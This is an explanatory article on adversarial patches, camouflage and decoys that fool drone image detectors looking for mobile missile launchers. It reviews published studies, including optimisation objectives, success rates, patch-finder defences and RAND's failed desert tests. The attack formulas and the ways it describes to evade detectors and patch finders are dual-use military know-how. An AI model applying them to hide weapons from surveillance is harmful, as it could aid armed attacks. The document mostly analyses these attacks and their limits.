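# Adversarial patches and decoys against drone sensors: hiding and faking mobile missile launchers

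## How software finds a launcher and how it can be misled

A mobile missile launcher, also called a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries a missile, raises it to a firing position and launches it. Some are purpose-built heavy trucks. Iran puts many of its launchers on commercial truck chassis and civilian trailers, which cost less and, according to Atashjameh's *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (2025), are easier to hide among ordinary traffic.

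A truck-mounted launcher can withstand almost no damage, so it is safe only while the enemy does not know where it is. A concrete silo is sturdier, but it never moves, so an attacker can aim at it years in advance. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Soviet planners reasoned that scattering launchers over a wide area in a crisis, often under forest, would force an attacker to use far more warheads to be sure of destroying them. That reasoning holds only while searching a wide area is slow. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of new American Army and Marine launchers as an open question and argues that it may depend on countering the other side's surveillance.

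Drones make the search faster, but they film far more than people can watch. Software now does much of the first review of the footage, and it makes mistakes that a person would not. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err. A decoy is a dummy object or false signal that the enemy is meant to mistake for real equipment. Claims about either should be sorted by where the evidence comes from. Many patches work when researchers paste them into digital images, but fewer work when printed and photographed from the air. Performance in combat is a separate question, and the combat record consists mostly of decoys.

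### From the camera to a decision

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could handle. They searched it frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The programme has since grown into a system that combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, and gives commanders options for a strike. More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

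Any such system has a detector near the start, a model that marks where objects are in an image and names them. Much of the early research attacked classifiers, which do the easier job of giving one label to a whole image. Armed forces rarely publish which detector they run. Researchers mostly attack the YOLO ("you only look once") family, and *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) clearly explains how the second version works.

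The image passes once through a stack of filters, which reduce it to a coarse grid. Each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide and produces five candidate boxes, so an image 640 pixels square yields 20 by 20 cells and 2,000 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height and a set of scores. The objectness score is the model's confidence that the box contains any object. The other scores rate how well the contents fit each class on the model's list, such as "person" or "truck".

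Nearly all of the 2,000 candidate boxes cover empty ground, and a confidence threshold removes them. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, so only boxes that scored above it raised an alarm. The software then merges overlapping boxes and draws the result on a screen.

At this point a person usually checks the images. The project leader for a reconnaissance drone at TAF Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, described the routine in an RBC-Ukraine interview about machine vision, *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*. Experienced crews fly over the same ground for months and compare each new picture with the last, looking for fresh tracks or newly dug earth. The software highlights shapes that resemble a vehicle or a camouflaged position. If a tired operator misses something, analysts at the command post review the video again and check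 it against other intelligence. This is a manufacturer's account of good practice, and practice under pressure may be worse. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer built around a fictional strike, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which is too little time to do much more than agree with the software.

Some systems have no human review step. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish test in which a drone detected, ranked and struck a vehicle by itself, although a pilot stood by in reserve and the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that, for some time, operators will continue to guide drones to the right area, where the drones will search by themselves, even if jamming has cut the link.

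It is hard for outsiders to establish how well the whole chain performs in war. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate, so the detector may already make many mistakes before anyone tries to fool it.

### Hiding a launcher and faking one

A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report something else as a target (a false positive). Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

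The trade-off between missed launchers and false alarms is worse than it looks because launchers are rare and trucks are common. Suppose a search area holds 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks, and a detector flags 90% of the launchers and only 1% of the trucks. It raises 109 alarms, of which 9 are launchers. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch the tenth launcher will have to check many more trucks.

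Someone who wants to protect a launcher can try to cause either error. To hide it, he needs a false negative, which only requires bringing the score below the detection threshold. If a launcher normally scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.4, a pattern that lowers the score to 0.35 hides it unless the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3. To fake a launcher, he needs a false positive, which may draw a missile or may only take up the time of an analyst who already has 100 lorries to dismiss.

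A human reviewer sees a false positive with a box around it and can reject it. A false negative has no box, so nobody looks at it unless someone is also watching the raw footage, as the Ukrainian analysts do. A dummy therefore has to convince a person as well as the program, while a pattern that fools only the program may be enough where people check only what the program marks.

Camouflage, adversarial patches and decoys also differ in what they deceive. Ordinary camouflage (nets, paint, branches, a barn) reduces what any observer can make out, but it usually covers only one kind of sensor. The TAF project leader says that nets hide vehicles easily by day, but that at night a running engine stands out sharply against cold ground in a thermal camera. An adversarial patch works on a model, and a person may still see both the patch and the truck. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial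 Patch*, suggested that people who noticed a patch might not understand its purpose and might take it for art. That seems unlikely on a vehicle's roof in a war zone, and the pattern may also reveal the vehicle to software, since some defences look for patches and mask them. A decoy works on both people and software, as long as it resembles the real thing in the bands that the sensors use.

Means and aims can cross. A patch can also produce a false positive, and the first famous one did exactly that.

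### From pixel noise to a sticker

Research on such errors in neural networks grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in 2013. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. For every image and network they tested, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set, the altered photographs showed quite different things, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". They called such altered images adversarial examples.

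The experiment showed that a photograph of a bus, changed very slightly in particular ways, may no longer be labeled a bus. Random noise rarely produces those changes. In a test on handwritten digits, images under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, whereas much smaller computed changes made the network they were designed for mislabel the image every time.

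*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that this happens because networks behave in a largely linear way. A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An image 224 pixels square in three colours supplies about 150,000 inputs. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 in size, and an attacker computes a pattern that shifts every input by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift changes the sum by only 0.0001 on average, but all the changes are in the same direction, so the total changes by about 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and change it by about 0.04.

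These are old results on old models. Better training has made many networks harder to fool in this way, but the weakness remains. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis in which it is a general property of convolutional networks, which most image detectors have used.

Pixel noise is useless on a truck because the deceiver does not control the enemy's image file, and no camera would pick up changes that faint. Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be invisible and completely replaced a small part of the image with a computed pattern. Their sticker, placed on a table beside a banana, changed a classifier's answer from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The same sticker worked in many scenes, so its maker did not need to know the scene beforehand.

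Brown and colleagues explained the effect by salience. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may hold several things, so it learns to pick out the most prominent, and the sticker was more prominent to the network than any real object. A detector reports every object separately, so they expected it to report such a patch as a toaster without affecting its results for the rest of the picture. By that account, a detector would report both a launcher and a toaster if the sticker were placed on a launcher, and hiding the launcher would require a patch designed for a different goal.

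### The usual objective

Thys and colleagues supplied one in 2019, for hiding people from surveillance cameras. In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its answers improve. Here the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the colours of the patch until the answers get worse. It tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(P) = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}$$

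$P$ is the patch, a grid of coloured pixels, and $L(P)$ is its total penalty. $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score that the detector gives to any candidate box in the patched image. Taking the highest makes sense because one box above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the weights on the other two terms, by trial.

The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

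$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Here $p$ is the colour of one patch pixel, $C$ is the set of colours the printer can make, and $c$ is one of them. The score is the sum, over all pixels, of the distance $|p-c|$ to the nearest printable colour. It is zero when every colour in the patch is printable.

The third term, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbours:

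$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in colour from the pixel below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference from the pixel to its right. With black as 0 and white as 1, a patch 100 pixels square with one half black and the other white scores about 100, while a checkerboard of single pixels the same size scores about 14,000. The term makes the algorithm favour broad blotches, which a camera has some chance of recording, over fine speckle.

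Thys and colleagues tested three versions of the first term on a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They counted how many of the people detected in the clean images were still detected with the patch in place, and tested a patch of random noise for comparison.

| Patch on the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 78% |
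| Computed to lower objectness times "person" score | 39% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26% |

The 100% is true by construction, since the detector's own output on the clean images served as the answer key. The noise row is a control that uses a patch of the same size without the computed pattern, which shows how much of the effect comes from covering the object. Attack success rate is the share of objects recognised before the attack that the model fails to recognise after it. The rate was 74% for the best patch and 13% for noise alone, so the computed pattern accounts for about 61 points, and a study that reported only the 74% would overstate the pattern's effect.

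Patches that attack the class score are weaker, and they tend to make the detector label the person as something else. One such patch looked like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. Lowering the objectness score avoids this because the detector no longer treats the candidate box as containing an object.

All these figures come from patches that the researchers pasted into photographs by computer. They also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it seemed to work quite well as long as the person held it in the right place, but they gave no success rate for it.

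In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) applied the same three terms, previously used on people, to cars under an overhead camera. They chose YOLOv3, which they acknowledge is not recent, partly because it exposes its objectness score, so they could directly measure what the patch lowers. This is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it means they tested the attack on a detector well suited to it.

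### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail in the next one. Turn the camera a few degrees or let a cloud pass, and the pixels no longer line up with the weakness that the algorithm found. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the variation into the calculation. They called the method expectation over transformation. Combined with the terms above, it asks for

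$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[L_{obj}(A(P, x, t))\big] + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}$$

$P^{*}$ is the finished patch, and $\arg\min_P$ means "the $P$ that makes what follows smallest". $X$ is a collection of images, and $x$ is an image drawn from it at random. $T$ is a range of possible changes, such as in angle, size and brightness, and $t$ is a random draw from that range. $A(P,x,t)$ is the picture that results from changing the patch by $t$ and placing it in image $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $x$ and $t$.

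Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the algorithm draws a batch of images and random changes, calculates how to adjust the patch to lower the average score over the batch, adjusts it slightly and draws again. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. After thousands of steps, the pattern does fairly well in most conditions, though it is perhaps not the best in any.

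Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of changes, the stronger the pattern has to be. The method also prepares the patch only for changes its designers include.

Two demonstrations presented at conferences in 2018 made the idea famous. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed texture on its shell and photographed it from many sides. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. A baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier was labelled as one in 59 of 100.

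In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Because artificial changes might miss real physical effects, they also used photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. Their classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every image from fixed test positions and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a car driving towards it.

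Those numbers are now cited well outside their original setting. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, a small network that recognized 17 kinds of American road sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the average rate at which the network gave the intended wrong answer fell to 70%. They did not test detectors, which must first find the object in the scene, and finding a vehicle is the hard part for a drone.

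### Knowing the model, or guessing it

In nearly all the strong results above, the researchers also had the advantage of having the target model on their own computer. An attack designed with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack, and it lets the algorithm calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attack is designed without access to the model. Woo and Lee describe their white-box setting as a way to find the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability, which also describes most of this literature.

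A launcher crew would normally be in the black-box position. Transfer, where an attack still affects a model it was not designed against, could help the crew. Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in 2013, even between networks trained on different images. In their digit tests, changes computed for one network raised another's error rate to between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four classifiers together and tested it on a fifth. They also found some transfer to a phone app they had no access to, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to a detector of a different design.

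*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a more recent study of aerial images, makes this distinction by giving the attacker access to two models and testing the results on others as well. An army that adapts a public model may give its opponent a useful starting point. How useful depends on how much the adaptation changed the model, which outsiders cannot tell.

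"Transfer" also refers to the step from digital images to printed objects. A patch can transfer in one sense but not the other. RAND, the American research institute, tested printed patches on a Jeep under a drone in the desert, and the patches failed.

### How much of the pattern the camera records

An overhead camera adds a difficulty that the turtle and the stop sign hardly faced, which is distance. The useful measure is ground sample distance, the width of ground covered by one image pixel. For a camera pointing straight down it follows from simple geometry:

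$$g = \frac{H d}{f}$$

Here $g$ is the ground sample distance, $H$ is the camera's height, $d$ is the width of one pixel on its sensor, and $f$ is its focal length. A camera with pixels 0.005 mm wide and a 100 mm lens gives 5 cm per pixel from 1,000 m and 30 cm from 6,000 m.

Consider a launcher 12 m long and 3 m wide, about the size of the Chinese truck that carries the DF-15 missile, with a square patch 2 m across on top. Say the patch has a pattern of 256 printed dots from side to side. Shrestha and colleagues give the number of dots that fall within one image pixel as the dot count times the ground sample distance, divided by the width of the patch.

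| | 5 cm per pixel | 30 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the image | 240 by 60 pixels | 40 by 10 pixels |
| Width of the 2 m patch | 40 pixels | about 7 pixels |
| Printed dots across one image pixel | 6.4 | 38.4 |

Even at 5 cm per pixel, the camera blends about 40 printed dots (6.4 by 6.4) into each pixel. At 30 cm per pixel it blends nearly 1,500, which reduces the whole design to about 49 coloured squares. As the drone climbs, the camera loses fine detail first, and a pattern that depends on that detail stops working. The patch still hides the ninth of the roof that it covers, but a plain tarpaulin of the same size would do that too.

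Coarse resolution also makes detection harder. At 30 cm per pixel, the launcher is little more than one cell long and a third of a cell wide on the grid that Thys and colleagues describe, and a truck that small is easy to miss even without a patch. The operator can get more detail by flying lower or fitting a longer lens. A 600 mm lens gives 5 cm per pixel from 6,000 m, but each frame covers only one thirty-sixth of the ground. A crew on the ground cannot know which of these views the drone will take, so it does not know what scale to design a patch for.

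The camera seldom points straight down. The nadir angle is the angle between its line of sight and the vertical. At 60 degrees, the target is twice as far away as the drone is high, and a flat roof looks half as deep, so a patch that measures 40 by 40 pixels from directly above measures 20 by 10.

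## Patches against overhead detectors, and a model that finds the patches

### Small patches on aircraft

Thys and colleagues hid people in photographs of pedestrians. A group led by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and including a team from the Dutch defence ministry, tried the same method on aerial images. Their paper, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), proposed using patches to hide aircraft from the software that searches drone footage. Covering a whole aircraft with a camouflage net is slow, and a patch might need to cover only a small part of it.

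Although the study is about drones, its images came from Google Earth and satellites. They belong to DOTA, a public collection with 16 kinds of labelled object, of which the researchers tried to hide only planes. They computed the patches on 2,200 image tiles, minimising the same penalty as Thys and colleagues, and tested them on another 850. The target was a copy of YOLOv2 already trained on DOTA, so this was a white-box attack on a detector that is now very old. Since a plane seen from above can point in any direction, they rotated the patch through all 360 degrees while computing it, and the finished patches consist mostly of circular patterns.

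The study measures average precision, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects detected) across all confidence thresholds. Unpatched planes score 100% because of how the test is set up, as unpatched people did in the test by Thys and colleagues.

| Patch, as a share of the width and height of the box around the plane | Random noise of the same size | Computed patch |
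|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the plane | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| 10%, on the plane | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 20%, beside the plane | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hid planes best. With the threshold set so that one report in five was a false alarm, the detector found none of the planes that carried it. But random noise of the same size lowered the detector's score by almost half, so the pattern itself accounts for about 47 points. The small patch, which covers only 1% of the box, is better evidence that the computed pattern matters. Noise of that size lowered the score by 6 points, and the pattern lowered it by another 56.

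Laying the patch on the ground beside the plane would be more convenient for a crew, but there it lowered the score by only 16 points more than noise did. Two smaller patches with about the same total area as the single small one worked no better. When the researchers shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it beat noise by 23.6 points, less than half the margin of a patch computed for that size.

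They then tried to make the small patch less noticeable by adding a penalty for colourfulness:

$$C = S + 0.3M$$

The penalty $C$ is calculated from two differences at each pixel: red minus green, and the average of red and green, minus blue. $S$ measures how widely these differences spread over the patch, and $M$ measures how far their averages lie from zero. Each is the square root of the sum of two squared figures, one for each difference. A grey patch has equal red, green and blue everywhere, so its penalty is zero. The duller patch lowered average precision much less than the colourful one, and Adhikari and colleagues concluded that colour is important in misleading the detector.

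The researchers had not put a printed patch on a real plane, though they expected one to have a similar effect. A launcher is also smaller than many planes. On an airliner with a 35 m wingspan, a patch a tenth as wide as the plane is 3.5 m across. With the same proportions, a patch on a launcher 12 m by 3 m would be 1.2 m by 0.3 m, which is four pixels by one at a resolution of 30 cm per pixel.

### Hiding the patch from people as well

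Wise and Plested (2022) objected in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* that armed forces were unlikely to use the Dutch patches because they were so conspicuous. Wise and Plested wanted a patch that would work against a detector without being noticeable to people.

They used five everyday photographs of aircraft and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies what is in them. They computed a separate patch for each photograph. Some adjustments to the patch increased the detector's error, and others reduced the colour distance, a measure of how different the patch would look to a human eye from the part of the photograph it covered.

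The finished patches cut average precision for aircraft from 99.99% to 6.71%. A conspicuous patch made by an existing method did about the same (7.27%), but its colour distance was half as large again. This looks like concealment at no cost. The trial runs show otherwise, because in some of them the researchers adjusted the patch less often to fool the detector:

| Adjustment to fool the detector | Colour distance | Average precision |
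|---|---|---|
| In every iteration | 2,635 | 10.88% |
| In every second iteration | 1,809 | 36.39% |
| In every fourth iteration | 854 | 67.56% |
| Plain white patch, for comparison | 5,313 | 68.64% |

Making a garish patch somewhat less conspicuous reduced its effectiveness only a little, but blending it in further reduced its effectiveness a lot. The patch that blended in best was hardly more effective than a blank white one.

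Wise and Plested called their best patch imperceptible, but they did not check this with human viewers, and its colour distance was more than three times that of the patch in the third row. They also tuned and tested the method on the same five photographs. A patch that matches the colours of one photograph may stand out in another if the light changes or the plane moves.

### A second model that looks for patches

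A drone operator can use a model, rather than people, to find patches. Van Etten trained a second detector to do this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022). Van Etten worked at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies.

The first test used ten published patches, some from Thys and colleagues and the rest from the Dutch study. Van Etten pasted them at random sizes and positions onto 1,667 satellite image tiles, and trained a version of YOLO adapted to overhead images to report them. On 1,029 further images it scored an F1 of 0.999. F1 is a single score for precision $P$ and recall $R$:

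$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 only when the model finds everything and raises no false alarms. Van Etten argued in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a plainer account of the same test, that if software can find a patch this easily, it hardly matters whether the patch confuses the plane detector. The operator can run both models and look wherever a patch is found.

The 0.999 score was easy to reach because the model had trained on the same ten patches. Van Etten therefore set up a harder test on VisDrone, real drone footage shot from widely varying heights and angles. Its labelled objects, from pedestrians to buses, are typically only about 34 pixels across. The detector looked for buses, cars, trucks and vans. Without any patches, its mean F1 was 0.55, and its F1 for trucks was only 0.43.

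Van Etten computed 24 new patches against this detector. They varied in size and colour, and most were partly transparent in the hope that this would make them harder to find. Van Etten trained the patch finder on ten of them and tested it on all 24. On average, the patches lowered the detector's F1 for vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch finder's average F1 was 0.68. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier for the patch finder to detect.

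Van Etten combined the vehicle score and the patch score by taking whichever was higher. By this measure, 19 of the 24 patches made the vehicle easier to find than it was with no patch. The two clearest exceptions were black and white patches that the patch detector had not seen in training. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. One of them also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the set, which seems to conflict with the Dutch finding about colour.

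Van Etten suggested that the finder missed them because it had trained on coloured patches, but this can't be the whole explanation. Two of the ten training patches were also labelled grey, and the finder scored 0.89 on two unseen grey patches whose labels show they are closely related to those two. Detection seems to depend on how closely a new patch resembles one in the training set.

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.55 is also rough, because the two tasks were scored differently. A vehicle counted as found only if the detector classified it correctly, so labelling a van as a car was an error, while the finder only had to report a patch. The finder's F1 also comes from a test set full of patches, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the finder would raise among 10,000 ordinary trucks. And an army could put the same patch on ordinary trucks, so that a patch would no longer indicate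 a launcher.

### Designs missing from the training set

Van Etten's scores and models are now dated, but newer tests support the point about resemblance. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained patch finders on one patch design at a time and tested them on everyday photographs. On new photographs with the same patch, the best finder was right about 99% of the time. On nine other designs, a different finder did best, averaging 80% on one collection of photographs and 77% on another. The finder that had scored 99% was among those whose accuracy fell the most. Kumar and Agarwal warned that such high scores can give "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict which patches will come next.

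Training a patch finder on one design makes for a harsh test, since a sensible operator would collect many. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 94 patches and 94,000 images of people seen from the ground. They retrained three patch finders on this collection and tested them on two designs it did not contain. Each finder erases what it finds, and then an ordinary detector looks for the person. Against one of the new designs, average precision for people rose from 4% to 71% with one finder, from 52% to 73% with another, and only from 18% to 22% with the third.

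A varied training set helps a good deal with unfamiliar patches, though not for every patch-finding model. Some methods avoid the problem by not training on adversarial patches. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) presents one designed for drones, which treats a patch as something covering the object.

### Rust, dirt and camouflage paint

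The other way to escape a patch finder is to make the patch look like something that belongs on a vehicle. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, computed patches that resemble rust. Their attack success rate was 95.7% on everyday photographs and 78.2% on aerial images, with lower rates in print. On the everyday photographs, the rate rose from 7.7% for a patch with a size ratio of 6% to 61.5% at 10.2% and 95.7% at 13.5%. A rust stain that large may well look odd on a launcher. The study measured naturalness by how closely the altered image resembled the original, which is a poor guide to whether a patch finder would report the patch.

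Zheng and colleagues tested patch finders on natural-looking patches, but on people instead of vehicles. They included two sets of patches made with image generators, which produce patterns that resemble ordinary pictures. In the table, overlap measures how closely the area a finder marked matches the true area of the patch, with 100% for a perfect match. SAC and NAPGuard are two of the finders.

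| Patch | Average precision for people, no defence | Overlap, SAC | Overlap, NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 33.9% | 20.9% | 65.2% |
| Natural-looking, first set | 73.5% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| Natural-looking, second set | 71.2% | 1.3% | 35.0% |

The finders largely missed the natural-looking patches, as Van Etten's finder had missed the two black and white ones. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military detectors, also reports that some defences work on early, noise-like patches but struggle with natural-looking ones. But the natural-looking patches in the table were much worse at hiding people (first column), so they would be of little use to a launcher crew even if a finder missed them.

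Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, measured the same trade-off on vehicles. They computed a pattern for the whole surface of a simulated vehicle in city scenes and used a language model to score how natural it looked, after checking the model's scores against those of 20 volunteers. YOLOv8, a fairly recent detector, had an average precision of 55.6% on the bare vehicle. A pattern computed without regard to looks lowered this to 12.4% but scored only 3.8 out of 10 for naturalness. Giving naturalness more weight raised the score to 6.4 but also raised average precision to 38.0%. Their final compromise had an average precision of 21.8% and a naturalness score of 5.9 in simulation. But when they printed the pattern on paper and stuck it to a toy truck, YOLOv8 detected the truck more easily than the bare toy (83.8% against 73.9%).

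It is still disputed whether a patch must always become less effective to evade a patch finder. In *SpaNN* (2025), the attacker knew how the finder worked and designed patches to evade it. As those patches became harder to find, their effect on the detector fell faster than the finder's success rate. *IAP* (2025) is a counter-example: its barely visible patches got past six defences and still changed the label. But those patches were digital, the attacker had access to the model's parameters, and the target was a classifier. Such faint changes would also be the first to blend into their surroundings in an overhead image.

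Newer designs replace the separate patch with computed camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a fixed palette of woodland, urban or desert colours and changes only the shapes, so the result resembles the angular splinter camouflage that armies already use. These patterns made several modern detectors worse at detecting people. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles a vehicle to match its surroundings, and reports an effect on detectors the attack was not designed against. Van Etten's objection is weaker against these designs because camouflage is normal on military vehicles, and a model that flagged every vehicle painted this way would mostly flag ordinary army lorries.

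## RAND's desert test with a Jeep and a drone

Few of the patterns described so far were ever tried outside a computer. A team at RAND printed its patches, took them into the desert and filmed them from a drone, then published two accounts of the project. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the flights and calls the printed patches "entirely ineffective". *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Pentagon, adds other experiments and concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies.

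### The flights and the four detectors

The researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, among cabins, parked vehicles and Joshua trees. A hired photographer followed it with a drone and shot 22 video sequences, most of them from 400 feet (122 m), though in some the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. The sun glared off the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle. These conditions distorted the colours of the patches, but they also made the Jeep harder to detect.

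Hartnett and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, the detector that Wise and Plested also used. All four had been trained on everyday photographs. The researchers left one unchanged and trained the others further, one on satellite images (30 cm per pixel), one on images from aircraft (15 cm per pixel) and one on RAND's own drone photographs of a Humvee in the Californian desert. None was state of the art, and none had been trained on images of the test site. The researchers thought this was realistic because they expected many users to run lightly adapted models in places unlike those in the training images.

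They computed the patches with a method that Lee and Kolter published in 2019. It works on the sum of the detector's errors:

$$L = L_{obj} + L_{reg} + L_{class} + L_{box}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the detector's error in determining whether a proposed region contains any object, and $L_{reg}$ is its error in placing the region. $L_{class}$ is its error in classifying the object, and $L_{box}$ is its error in drawing the final box. The algorithm treats the detector's output on the clean image as correct and adjusts the patch to maximize $L$.

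Thys and colleagues only lowered the objectness score, which makes the detector miss objects. In Lee and Kolter's method, false boxes and missed objects both raise the total error, and the finished patches produced both. In the satellite images, the detector drew many false boxes on the patches, which also suppressed the detection of real objects around them.

### Pasted into test images

For each version, the researchers computed two square patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide, and pasted them into test images. As a control, they pasted in squares of random pixels of the same sizes. The table covers the two versions that worked reasonably well on clean images. Precision means average precision, and both it and recall are averages over looser and stricter rules for how well a box must fit the object.

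| Patch in the image | Aircraft version, precision | Aircraft version, recall | Humvee version, precision | Humvee version, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 62% | 71% | 77% |
| Random, 160 pixels | 40% | 56% | 71% | 76% |
| Computed, 160 pixels | 19% | 49% | 14% | 74% |
| Random, 320 pixels | 27% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| Computed, 320 pixels | 0% | 1% | 2% | 73% |

In the aircraft version, the large computed patch hid nearly every vehicle from the detector, although random pixels alone had already lowered recall from 62% to 38%. In the Humvee version, precision fell sharply but recall barely changed. For recall, an object counted as found if its box was among the detector's 100 highest-scoring boxes in the image, however low its score. So the detector still drew a box around the Humvee almost as often as before, but false boxes outscored it. Whether an operator would see the Humvee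 depends on where he sets the score threshold.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that these digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero. That is too strong for the Humvee version, because precision also falls sharply when a detector finds the vehicle but produces many false alarms.

We can learn little from the other two versions because, on clean images, the satellite version had a precision of only 5% and the version without further training scored zero.

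The patches were also very large. The researchers cut the satellite images into tiles 512 pixels square. The smaller patch covered about 10% of a tile and the larger one 39%. At 30 cm per pixel, the smaller patch would be 48 m wide on the ground.

### On the roof and beside the track

For the flights, the researchers printed patches on several kinds of paper, the largest on matte sheets 4 feet (1.2 m) square. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They admitted that putting a patch on the roof made little sense for hiding the Jeep, because a patch designed to create false detections would replace one detection with several. They put it there so the Jeep could carry it past many different backgrounds.

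Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. In the frames they published, the detector drew no false boxes on the patches and still detected the Jeep, usually as some kind of truck.

The researchers then checked whether they had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false boxes, while a photograph of a white wall produced none, so printing had not ruined the pattern. A patch pasted digitally into a desert frame also worked, so the scenery was not the problem. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false boxes on the patches. The researchers suspected that the change in size and light was responsible.

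The researchers thought the patch's size was the most likely reason it failed. The printed sheet was about a fortieth as wide as the 48 m that the patch represented in the satellite images. In a digital test, they shrank either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size, which would only reduce a 160-pixel-wide patch to 143 pixels, and the effect disappeared.

The usual remedy is to average over random sizes and angles while computing the patch, as Thys and colleagues did. Hartnett and colleagues tried this on only one patch, using sizes from half to double the original, and saw no improvement. But that range was too narrow for the flights. A 1.2 m print appears at least 80 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel frame only if the view is no more than 29 m across, which requires a telephoto lens from 400 feet.

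Zhang and colleagues describe the same flights slightly differently, with three versions of the detector instead of four. They write that the patches did distract the detector when the drone was low. At 100 feet (30 m), the detector marked the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the effect stopped because the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as success, since the detector still found the Jeep when it marked it twice.

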